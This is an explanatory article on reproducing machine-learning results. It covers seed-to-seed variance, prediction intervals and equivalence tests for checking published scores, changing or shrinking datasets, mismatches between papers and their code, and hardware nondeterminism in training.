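Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that results changed markedly with the sampling of the data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters. They argued that anyone who claims one algorithm beats another should ideally repeat the entire process many times while varying all of these. That takes too much computation, so researchers do only part of it.

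Later work has measured the spread in more detail. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a published family of language models, to give ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is encouraging for anyone who can train a language model only once, although a single odd result could still be due to an unlucky seed.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. Some of the models classified pictures and others forecast quantities such as road traffic. Only the seed changed within an experiment, so the spreads leave out whatever different hardware or software would add. These are some of the results for picture classifiers:

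| Model | Dataset | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.05 | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet-101 | Oxford Flowers | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 |
| ViT-B/16, already trained on other pictures | Oxford Flowers | 99.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

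The first row amounts to an independent check of ResNet-20, although Coakley and Gundersen were not trying to verify the original paper. They built the network in a current software library, followed the published settings and trained on 45,000 pictures, but for about 10% more steps than the original. The published accuracy of 91.25% is only 0.06 points above the mean of their 100 runs.

Borrowing a spread from a similar model is risky, as the other rows show. On the same images, ResNet-56 varied about three times as much as either the shallower or the deeper network. The spread also depends on training time. The best and worst ResNet-20 runs were 11 points apart after 10 passes through the data, but only 1.2 points apart after 200. Estimating the spread from shortened runs will therefore probably make the pass mark much too loose.

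Scores don't always follow a bell curve. Of the 122 sets of runs that Coakley and Gundersen tested, 39 clearly departed from one, and 37 of those came from forecasting models. In one case, the best and worst runs of a small forecasting model called NLinear were almost ten standard deviations apart. Five runs of a model like that could easily all look ordinary and miss the occasional terrible one. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that people should try to reproduce distributions of scores instead of single numbers.

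Seeds are only one source of noise. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, separate the variance of a test score into two parts:

variance of the score = evaluation noise + training instability

Evaluation noise arises because the test set is a finite sample, and a different sample would give the same model a different score. Training instability is the real difference in quality between models from different training runs. For ResNet-20, the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of about √(0.0875 × 0.9125 / 10,000), or 0.28 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.22 points due to the seed.

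Anyone who reuses the paper's test set can mostly ignore evaluation noise when checking the published number, because both scores come from the same images. That noise does matter when judging whether the method would beat its baseline on other images of the same kind, and training with more seeds doesn't reduce it.

Cross-validation can help when the dataset is small. The checker repeatedly reshuffles the data into new training and test sets, retrains each time and averages the scores. Eve and colleagues give the variance of that average over K splits as

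σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches τ, because all the splits draw on the same limited data. A common approximation suggests that there is little to gain beyond about five splits when a fifth of the data goes to testing. Eve and colleagues found that the benefit lasted longer. On real data, 20 splits reduced evaluation noise by as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have.

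Reshuffling the data into new splits does not replace the check on the published number, because it abandons the official test set and so measures a different quantity. It is better suited to a second comparison of the method with its baseline. Scores from different splits are also not independent, so the formulas below, which assume independent runs, would give intervals that are too narrow.

### A prediction interval for the published number

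In this invented example, a paper reports an accuracy of 79.4% for its new method and 78.0% for the baseline, with one run of each. An outside team retrains the new method with five seeds and gets 78.1, 78.9, 79.3, 78.5 and 78.7. The mean is 78.7 and the standard deviation is 0.45.

None of the new runs reached 79.4. To decide whether that is a problem, the team can ask where one more run of the same recipe would be likely to land. The answer is a prediction interval:

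mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of retrainings and s is the standard deviation of their results. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the single published run, and the 1/k for the uncertainty in the mean of the retrainings. The factor t comes from a standard statistical table and allows for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval from five retrainings, t is 2.78.

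78.7 ± 2.78 × 0.45 × √1.2 = 78.7 ± 1.4

The interval runs from 77.3 to 80.1. It contains 79.4, so the published number passes.

If the published score came from one ordinary run of the same recipe, and scores follow a bell curve, this test will wrongly fail it about one time in twenty. The more familiar confidence interval for the mean, which leaves out the 1 under the square root, would run from about 78.1 to 79.3 and exclude the published score. It would be the wrong interval to use here because it estimates the average of many runs, and a single run can easily fall outside it.

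### The best of several seeds

The published score passed, but it may not have come from an ordinary run. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 78.7 + 1.54 × 0.45, or about 79.4. If the authors trained ten models and reported only the best, their expected score would be almost exactly the one in the paper.

The retrainings cannot show whether this happened. Given the uncertainty in five runs, a single run reported without selection would score at least 79.4 roughly one time in nine, which is too often to justify an accusation. If the published scores in many papers were consistently near the top of the intervals that retrainers found, selection would be a likely explanation.

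When a paper states how many runs were made, the checker should use the same statistic for the new runs. A best-of-ten score should be compared with the best of ten new runs, or a published mean with the mean of the new runs. The original ResNet paper reports enough to do this for its 110-layer network.

It also matters how the authors picked the best run. Picking it by its test-set score is leakage, but picking it on validation data is fine. Eve and colleagues treat selection on validation data as part of the learning procedure, so a retrainer should copy it by training the same number of models and selecting among them in the same way.

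### Checking the gain

The paper's main claim, though, is that the new method improves on the baseline by 1.4 points. To test it, the outside team also trains the baseline five times, tuning it as carefully as the new method. The baseline averages 78.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The gain in the team's runs is 78.7 − 78.4, or 0.3 points.

The uncertainty in that gain comes from both sets of runs:

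standard error = √(0.45²/5 + 0.4²/5) ≈ 0.27

With ten runs in all, the critical t value is 2.31, and the 95% interval for the average gain is 0.3 ± 0.6, or about −0.3 to 0.9. The interval includes zero, so the new method may be no better than the baseline. Retraining reproduces the published number but not the claimed gain of 1.4, which lies outside the interval.

These two verdicts are consistent, even though the claimed gain is the difference between two published scores that both pass. The baseline's prediction interval runs from 77.2 to 79.6, which includes the published 78.0. But the published score for the new method was 0.7 points above its retrained average, and the published baseline was 0.4 points below its own. Together these account for 1.1 of the 1.4 points claimed. A prediction interval for the difference between one run of each method would run from about −1.2 to 1.8, so the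 authors could have honestly got a gain of 1.4 through luck, but they were wrong to present it as what the method usually delivers.

The verdict depends heavily on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | New result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New mean within 5% of 79.4 | 78.7, with 75.4 to 83.4 allowed | pass |
| 79.4 inside the prediction interval | 77.3 to 80.1 | pass |
| New method's mean above the baseline's | 78.7 against 78.4 | pass |
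| Interval for the gain entirely above zero | −0.3 to 0.9 | fail |
| Interval for the gain includes 1.4 | −0.3 to 0.9 | fail |

The first and third rows are RECLAIM's default rules for a point estimate and for beating a baseline. This paper would pass under both. If the target were the size of the improvement, RECLAIM would fail the paper.

A published comparison can rank two programs in the wrong order. Coakley and Gundersen describe earlier work on two programs that pick out names in text, with reported scores of 90.94 and 91.21. When researchers reran both with many random seeds, the program with the lower published score generally did better.

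### How many seeds are enough

The answer depends on what the seeds are for. The middle column of the table below gives the half-width of the prediction interval for one published score, as a multiple of s. The right-hand column gives the half-width of the interval for the gain in the invented case, assuming both methods have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points.

| Runs of each method | Prediction interval (± multiples of s) | Interval for the gain (± points) |
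|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

For checking a single published number, five runs seem a reasonable minimum, and going beyond ten helps little. However many runs are added, the allowed gap can't shrink below 1.96 standard deviations, because the published score is still only one run. Five runs leave the standard deviation uncertain, since a measured value of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.27 to 1.3.

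Gains are harder to check. The number of runs needed is proportional to (s/gain)², so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. In the invented case, three or four runs of each method would usually be enough to detect a true gain of 1.4 points, but detecting one of 0.3 points with 80% probability would take just over 30 runs of each. That may be impractical for a model that is expensive to train, in which case the sensible conclusion is that nobody knows whether such a small gain is real.

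Sometimes the checker can retrain only once. One run has no measurable spread, so the checker has to borrow a standard deviation from the authors or from a study of a similar model. If two single runs both have a standard deviation σ, 95% of their differences will fall within 1.96 × σ × √2. This range depends heavily on which standard deviation the checker borrows. Coakley and Gundersen's figure for ResNet-20 gives 0.6 points either way, while their figure for ResNet-56 gives 1.7 points.

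### Why "no significant difference" is not proof of a match

Sloppy work can widen the prediction interval, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the outside team had stopped after two runs, with scores of 78.3 and 79.1. The mean would still be 78.7, but the interval would run from about 70 to 87, and almost any published score would have passed. The team could truthfully report no significant difference between its result and the published one, but only because two runs were too few to detect one.

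A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two results are the same. If the difference is not significant, the results may agree, or there may be too little data to tell. To show that they agree, the checker needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the results differ by too much. The checker first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and declares a match only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

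The margin should depend on the size of the claimed gain. If a paper claims a gain of 1.4 points, a discrepancy of 0.2 in the new method's score hardly matters, while one of 1.0 would cancel most of the gain. A checker might choose a margin of half the claimed gain, or 0.7 points. The invented paper could not pass this stricter test however many times the team retrained the new method, because its single published run leaves an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way. Only the authors can reduce that uncertainty, by reporting more runs.

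Equivalence testing also allows an "undecided" result, which is often the right one. In the invented case, the interval for the gain rules out 1.4 points, so that part of the claim fails. But if the team had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.5 points would be too small to matter, it could not say that the two methods are practically equal either, because the interval extends to 0.9.

The original ResNet-110 paper reported a mean error of 6.61% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Coakley and Gundersen's 100 runs had a mean error of 6.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The means differ by 0.17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.37. Anyone who had set a margin of half a point in advance could call this a demonstrated match. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five original runs, but the interval would have been about 1.7 times as wide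 if the paper had published only a single score.

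## Getting the same training data and the full recipe

Anyone retraining ResNet-20 can download CIFAR-10 as a single file in a few minutes. Many other benchmarks aren't available as a single file, or have several versions with the same name. Even with CIFAR-10, a researcher still needs to know how many of the 50,000 training images to use and how to prepare them. A difference in the dataset version, the number of images or their preparation can change the score, whether or not the published claim is sound.

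### What "the same training data" has to mean

An ordinary retraining has to use the same version of the dataset, with the same examples, labels, split and filtering, and the same preparation and augmentation. An exact repeat also needs the examples in the same order. Two training runs can use a dataset with the same name and still differ in most of these respects.

Kinetics, a family of datasets for recognising human actions in ten-second video clips, has two editions with nearly the same name. Kinetics-700 came out in 2019. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020) introduced another edition with the same number of classes and new clips added to each. A paper that mentions only "Kinetics-700" could be referring to either edition.

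Code can load the right pictures with the wrong labels. TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, keeps its validation pictures in one folder and their labels in a separate text file. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper whose released code took each label from the folder name, so all 10,000 pictures got the same label. A model's loss, a measure of error, was 8.898 with those labels and 2.288 with the correct ones, compared with the published 2.303.

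Some datasets have no official split. EuroSAT, the satellite image dataset in RECLAIM's target for SharpZO, has 27,000 images that its makers did not divide into training and test sets, so two papers reporting EuroSAT accuracy may have tested on different images. SharpZO also trains on only 16 images per class, or 160 in all, and anyone retraining it needs to know which 160 were used.

Filtering matters most for data from the web. LAION-5B lists 5.86 billion web images with captions, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that developers of image generators typically train on a filtered part of it. One widely used part, LAION-Aesthetics, contains images that a separate model rated as attractive. Rebuilding it requires the same rating model and the same cut-off score.

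Preparation happens once per example and includes resizing pictures, subtracting the average pixel value, and cutting text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Augmentation makes random changes on every pass, such as the crops and mirror images in the original ResNet training. Someone retraining the model needs the rule for these changes, but needs the same individual crops and order of examples only for an exact repeat. Otherwise, differences in these are part of run-to-run variation.

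### Datasets that shrink

The official release of Kinetics is a list of YouTube videos, so the dataset loses examples whenever someone deletes a video or makes it private. *MoViNets* (2021) reports how much was left on 20 September 2020:

| Dataset | Released | Training clips left | Share of original training clips | Share of original validation clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | May 2017 | 215,435 | 87.5% | 88.4% |
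| Kinetics-600 | August 2018 | 364,305 | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Kinetics-700 | July 2019 | 524,595 | 96.2% | 95.9% |

That is a loss of about 4% a year. A team that downloaded Kinetics-400 on that date had about 31,000 fewer training clips than a team that downloaded it at release. The MoViNets researchers reported their scores on the surviving clips, although this put them at a disadvantage against older work. Two downloads on the same day can also differ because some videos are unavailable in some countries, as *AViD Dataset* (2020) points out.

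The validation clips, on which Kinetics papers usually report scores, disappeared at about the same rate as the training clips. If a retrained model scores lower than the original, the cause may be the missing training clips, the changed test or both. If the original weights are available, re-scoring them on the remaining validation clips helps show whether the test matters. If the original model still gets its published score, the changed test is probably not the cause. The effect of the missing training clips is harder to measure. A rough estimate comes from removing another eighth of the clips at random, retraining and measuring how far the score falls, though the videos that people delete are not a random sample.

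Looking for a fuller copy first is worthwhile. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) found significantly more complete versions of Kinetics in two other places, and used one hosted by the CVDF, a foundation that stores research datasets. The team also published details of the samples it still lacked, so later teams can leave out the same ones.

Even if a link in a dataset still works, the image behind it may have changed. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) warns of this problem in LAION-5B, which consists of links, and reports that about 10% of the links its researchers tried were dead.

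One remedy is to store the files themselves, but that requires permission to copy them. AViD therefore uses videos with Creative Commons licences, which allow sharing, and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) uses images that nobody owns. Stored datasets can still change, so anyone retraining a model needs to know which version was used originally. When a Public Domain 12M image needs replacing, for example, the maintainers pick a similar one from about 25 million spares.

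Sometimes the makers of a dataset withdraw it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, took it offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Nobody should try to recover the original to get an exact match. A retrainer can use the cleaned edition for both the new method and the baseline and say so, though this is strictly a replication on new data.

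### Example counts and checksums

The easiest check is to count the examples. A retrainer who expects 246,000 clips and finds 215,000 knows that some are missing. A matching count is much weaker evidence that the data is the same. *Theia* (2026) used 100,000 images downloaded from Incidents1M, another collection distributed as links. The download program replaced each link that failed permanently with a new one from the remaining 1.7 million. This suited the paper's purpose, but a team that ran the same program a year later could get a different set of exactly 100,000 images. The program also had to guard against error pages saved under image file names, which a simple file count would include.

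A checksum can catch both problems. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost always changes the string. The CIFAR-10 loader in torchvision, a widely used image library, automatically compares the downloaded file with a stored checksum. For a dataset made up of many files, authors can publish a list of example names with a checksum for each, so readers can find the ones that are missing or altered.

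Data that fail a checksum may still be usable. Saving an image again in the same format can change its checksum without visibly changing the image. A matching checksum covers only the file it was calculated from, so a match on the raw download does not confirm that the retrainer filtered or split the data correctly. Authors can help by also publishing a list of the examples used in training. Without that list, the best available check is to compare the number of examples in each class and split with the numbers in the paper, then look through a few dozen examples.

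### When the starting model's data are secret

Many papers fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they take a model already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on a smaller one. Retraining everything from scratch also requires the original dataset, which may not be available. SharpZO has this problem even though it learns only a prompt for CLIP, because OpenAI has never released the 400 million captioned images it used to train CLIP.

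An outsider can download CLIP's weights, repeat SharpZO's training on the 160 EuroSAT pictures and compare the result with the published 79.42%. A match would show only that SharpZO reaches about this score when it starts from these weights. It would not reproduce CLIP's training, where most of the learning took place. It also could not rule out leakage, because nobody outside OpenAI can check whether EuroSAT's test pictures were among the 400 million CLIP was trained on.

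Any leakage would be more of a problem for SharpZO's score than for its comparison with ZIP, because both methods start from the same CLIP weights and leakage could raise both scores. Leakage could still skew the comparison if one method makes better use of the leaked data than the other.

The retrainer also has to start from the same version of the pretrained model. If the original team used a model that a company offers only as an online service, the company may change it or shut it down, and then nobody can check even the conditional claim.

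A harder test would be to run SharpZO on a similar model with known training data, such as an open version of CLIP trained on one of LAION's datasets. A gain there would show that the method does not depend on OpenAI's particular weights. This would be a replication on new data, but not a completely independent one, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which images and captions to keep.

### Language models released with their data

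Most leading language models were trained on text that their developers keep secret, but a few groups publish everything. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 along with their training text (a public collection called the Pile). It also released the order in which the text was used, so outsiders can work out what a Pythia model had been trained on at any point. The 45 extra runs in PolyPythias built on this release.

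Pythia models still need careful labelling because each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy with duplicates removed. Parts of the Pile have also been withdrawn. One was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, which a major host took down in 2023 after a copyright complaint.

DCLM (2024), short for DataComp for Language Models, tests how the choice of training data affects a model. Every team gets the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and uses a fixed training recipe. Teams compete on how they filter the pool. The models range from 412 million to 7 billion weights, so an outsider with a limited budget can retrain one of the smaller ones.

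The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are closer to ordinary commercial models, which developers train in several stages. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, came with the data and code for each stage and with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider can start from a checkpoint and repeat one stage without paying to rerun the earlier ones. If a model's training data is secret, outsiders can repeat only the stages that come after its release.

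### The recipe, item by item

Released code should settle most questions that a paper leaves open, but the two often disagree. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare 36 papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, with their code. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, most of them in these categories:

| What the paper and code disagreed about | Contradictions | Papers affected |
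|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 41 | 26 |
| Objective (the quantity that training tries to reduce) | 41 | 22 |
| Data | 40 | 20 |
| Architecture (the design of the network) | 33 | 18 |
| Evaluation procedure | 30 | 20 |
| Training procedure | 22 | 16 |
| Metric | 21 | 13 |

No human validated these counts, and the agents did not test how far each contradiction changed a score. Some may make no difference.

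**Settings.** One ICML paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 in its text, but its training scripts and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001. In such cases, Wang and colleagues follow the paper and flag the conflict. This is right for testing the method as described, but the published score may well have come from the code's settings. If training takes little compute, it is better to try both settings.

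An older version of the code sometimes contains the settings needed to reproduce a result. When an AI agent tried to reproduce a paper called HELIX, it rebuilt the network described in the text but kept the batch size of 32 from the released code. An earlier version in the project's history matched the paper's network and used a batch size of 8 and a slightly lower learning rate. With those settings, the error on one task fell from 0.153 to 0.130, which was within the range that Wang and colleagues had set from five human-checked runs.

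**Schedule.** Papers give the length of training either in steps or in passes through the data, and converting between them requires the batch size and the number of training examples. ResNet-20's 64,000 steps are about 164 passes through 50,000 images but 182 passes through 45,000. If the original training used a batch of 32 on each of eight processors, the total batch was 256, so someone who retrains on one processor with a batch of 32 is using a different recipe.

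**Stopping rule.** The reported model may be the final one or the best checkpoint from training. If it was the best checkpoint, the retrainer needs to know how often the authors saved checkpoints and which data they used to choose among them. Some programmers call the test set "validation", so a file's name isn't enough to identify that data.

**How the settings were searched.** The final learning rate is usually chosen through a search, and a full account includes the values tried, the number of trials and the data used to choose among them. A reproduction can reuse the chosen settings to test the published recipe, or repeat the search to test whether the original procedure finds good settings again. Repeating the search takes more compute but is the fairer way to treat a baseline. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* recommends sharing the code for tuning and for the baselines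 along with the main program.

**Software versions.** Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, checked 1,008 code repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers for the two files Python programmers most often use to list required libraries. Only 39.2% had such a file. Some of the other projects may have listed their libraries elsewhere, but even a proper list can omit version numbers. The installer then fetches the current version of each library, whose default settings may differ from those in the version the authors used. A single command can create a complete list with version numbers.

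**Evaluation script.** A correctly trained model can still get the wrong score if the retrainer combines its results differently. One paper in Wang and colleagues' collection measures the distance between learned and correct formulas, but neither the paper nor the released code specifies how to combine the distances for four formulas. An AI agent reported their sum, 60, rather than their average, 15.

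### How complete is released code?

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (2026), Iversen, Nasri and two colleagues introduced AuditOwl, an AI system that compares the claims in a paper with its code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025 and could retrieve code for 87. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) puts the share of papers with code at only around 50% for three large conferences in 2024, but that figure covers all accepted papers, including theoretical ones that may not need code.

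AuditOwl flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high in severity. Most involved incomplete code or differences between the paper's description and what the code does. AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced in just 8% of the papers.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. This is good evidence that a typical AuditOwl finding is real. It doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed, because the researchers checked only its findings.

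The 8% figure also makes the problem look worse than it is for most people retraining a model, because they need the code for only one or two results. They can still retrain the main model if the script for a minor table is missing.

A wrong setup can be harder to notice than missing code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 reproduction problems that users had reported on GitHub, where most researchers publish their code. Depending on the conference, 52–59% of these were what the study calls silent wrong setups, such as a configuration that differs from the published one. The study included only papers with at least one reported problem, so these figures don't measure how many papers have such problems.

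### A comparison from psychology

Data preparation is hard to audit because it usually happens before the part of the work that authors share. In psychology, for example, the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had 67 teams try to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Teams starting from the raw data had to clean it, exclude some participants and construct the variables for the analysis.

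The remaining cases don't show that the data were prepared badly, because much of the drop may reflect missing files. The percentages correspond to 39 and 19 of the 67 reports, and the raw data were fully available for only 31. If all 19 successes came from those 31, the success rate with full raw data was about 61%, slightly higher than the rate from the final data. Either way, an outsider cannot check a step without its inputs.

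Someone who retrains on CIFAR-10 is like the teams with the final dataset, since other people have already collected and labelled the pictures. Reproducing a paper that built its own training set from web pages is closer to starting from raw data, so the filtering code matters as much as the training code.

### What to gather first, and when to write to the authors

It makes sense to begin with whatever could end the project or waste the most computing time:

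1. **A fixed copy of the paper and code.** Some of the Institute for Replication's teams found files that seemed to have changed after publication. A retrainer should save a copy, record the exact version and look through the project's history for the one closest to the paper's submission.
2. **The training data and any pretrained weights.** Without them there may be nothing to retrain. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 code repositories produced by AI research agents and excluded 92 for lack of evidence, 79 of them because a dataset or checkpoint was unavailable.
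3. **The test set and evaluation script.** If the authors released weights, re-scoring them is a quick test of this part. When that does not return the published number, there is no point in starting a long training run yet.
4. **The software.** A training run of a few minutes is enough to expose most installation problems.
5. **The settings, schedule, stopping rule and search.** These fit in a table with one column for the paper and one for the code. Any row with a gap or a conflict is a possible question for the authors.

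Before writing to a paper's authors, the retrainer should read the issues that other users have reported on GitHub, including closed ones, which often contain the fix. An AI agent can also look for problems in the paper and code. The best agent that Li and colleagues tested read each ICLR 2026 paper and its code without running anything, at an average cost of $1.26 per paper. For about 90% of the papers, it found something related to a problem that users had reported, and for about 60% it found essentially the same problem.

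If the data are missing, it is best to write to the authors straight away. Otherwise, the best time to write is after completing the table and before the full training run. Waiting until a run has failed wastes compute and tempts the retrainer to keep changing settings until the score matches. A reply can make a large difference, and Edward Raff reproduced hardly any of the papers whose authors did not answer him.

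Specific questions are easier to answer. "Did the ResNet-20 in your results table train on 45,000 pictures or 50,000?" takes one line to answer, while "How do I reproduce your paper?" could take a week. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) offers a useful format for larger requests, a table in which authors gave each experimental figure or table in the main text its own row and linked it to the code that produced it. A retrainer can ask for a single row like this. A licence is also worth requesting if the code has none. About half of the ICML repositories that Wolter and Veeramacheneni checked had no licence, and in that case GitHub's terms let other people view and copy a project but not use it in other ways.

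The retrainer should publish any answers received by email along with the result, because the paper and code alone are not enough to reproduce a score that depends on those answers. If no answer comes, the retrainer has to choose a value for each missing setting and write it down before training starts.

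## Randomness and hardware: why the same run gives different numbers

Even with the right data and a complete recipe, running the same training script twice on the same computer will often produce two different networks. Some of the difference comes from randomness built into the recipe, which setting a seed makes repeatable. The rest comes from how graphics processors do arithmetic, which a seed doesn't control.

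### Random choices made on purpose

The seed controls the initial weights, the data order, the random crops and often dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. All this randomness tends to improve the final model, so removing it would change the method. Fixing the seed keeps the randomness but makes the program draw the same sequence of random numbers in every run.

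A training run often uses several random seeds. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues had to set four to control randomness in one training library (TensorFlow) and the supporting Python software.

The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose training outsiders can recompute exactly. They point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own random-number generator, so one seed produces three different sequences. They instead used a generator that calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the sequence is the same on any hardware.

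### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, so the computer rounds it, and it rounds again after almost every addition. With the standard 64-bit numbers in most programming languages:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after adding 0.3. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5.

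Neural networks mostly use number formats with fewer bits, which round more coarsely. One common 16-bit format rounds 2049 to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Graphics processors usually keep running totals in a format with more bits, which reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

To calculate the change to each weight, the training program adds up contributions from every picture in the batch. A graphics processor divides this work among thousands of parallel threads. When several threads add to the same total, the hardware performs the additions one at a time, in no guaranteed order. If the order changes between runs, the total can differ in its last digit, even though the numbers being added are the same.

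Pham and colleagues list two further causes. Some libraries time several ways of doing an operation and use the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change which method is used and how the result is rounded. Programs also often prepare training images in several parallel processes. If the images go into training as soon as they are ready, their order varies between runs even with a fixed seed.

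### How training amplifies the difference

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much a last-digit difference affects training. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness controlled, then trained it again after changing a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

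After one pass through the data, the two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%. After three passes, they were more than ten points apart, at 41.27% and 30.85%. When training ended after 500 passes, they were nearly equal again, at 90.12% and 90.0%.

Summers and Dinneen trained a network 100 times, each time making a tiny change to one initial weight. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures. When they varied all the sources of randomness at once, including all the initial weights, the figure was 10.7%. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps.

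This instability occurs only in networks with at least one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). In a model without one, the same kind of change altered no test predictions.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same sensitivity in short training runs, where slightly changing one initial weight changed 7.0–7.5% of predictions. The effect was smaller when the change came later in training, but it fades slowly. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, the scores still varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start.

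### Separating the seed from the machine

In 2020, Pham and colleagues trained six networks in sets of 16 runs, first with the seeds free to vary and then with all of them fixed. The hardware and software stayed the same within each set. For five of the networks, the table shows the largest gap between the best and worst accuracy in a set.

| Network | Task | Gap with seeds free (points) | Gap with seeds fixed (points) |
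|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-38 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

For the small digit networks, nearly all the variation came from the seed. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs whose seeds were not fixed barely learned anything, which Pham and colleagues attribute to unlucky initial weights. With the seed fixed, all the runs started from the same weights and none failed. Testing only that seed would not have revealed that the network often fails to train.

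Fixing the seeds made no clear difference for the three larger networks. The gaps in the table are extreme cases, since each is the largest from 11 combinations of software versions, and the test sets had only 2,500 pictures. Standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points better reflect the usual variation in these networks. Accuracy on individual classes varied much more. In one set of fixed-seed runs, the best WideResNet recognised 19 of 21 camels and the worst recognised 8.

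In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of the 901 researchers and practitioners who responded did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone could make runs differ.

Summers and Dinneen went further and varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points for the initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for the arithmetic of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. If these effects simply added up, varying all four together would give

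√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points

The measured figure was 0.26. Any one source of randomness is enough to change the course of training, and the others then add little, so fixing three of the four barely reduces the variation between runs.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to several kinds of processor. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, pairs of networks classified 14.89% of test images differently when only the seed varied, and 14.68% when only the arithmetic varied. On a TPU, a Google processor that works in a fixed order, accuracy did not vary once the seeds were fixed.

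Even on a TPU, results depend on the order of the input. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into one batch and changed only their order between runs, and the trained networks made different predictions. Mathematically, every run should have produced the same network, because the sums contained the same numbers.

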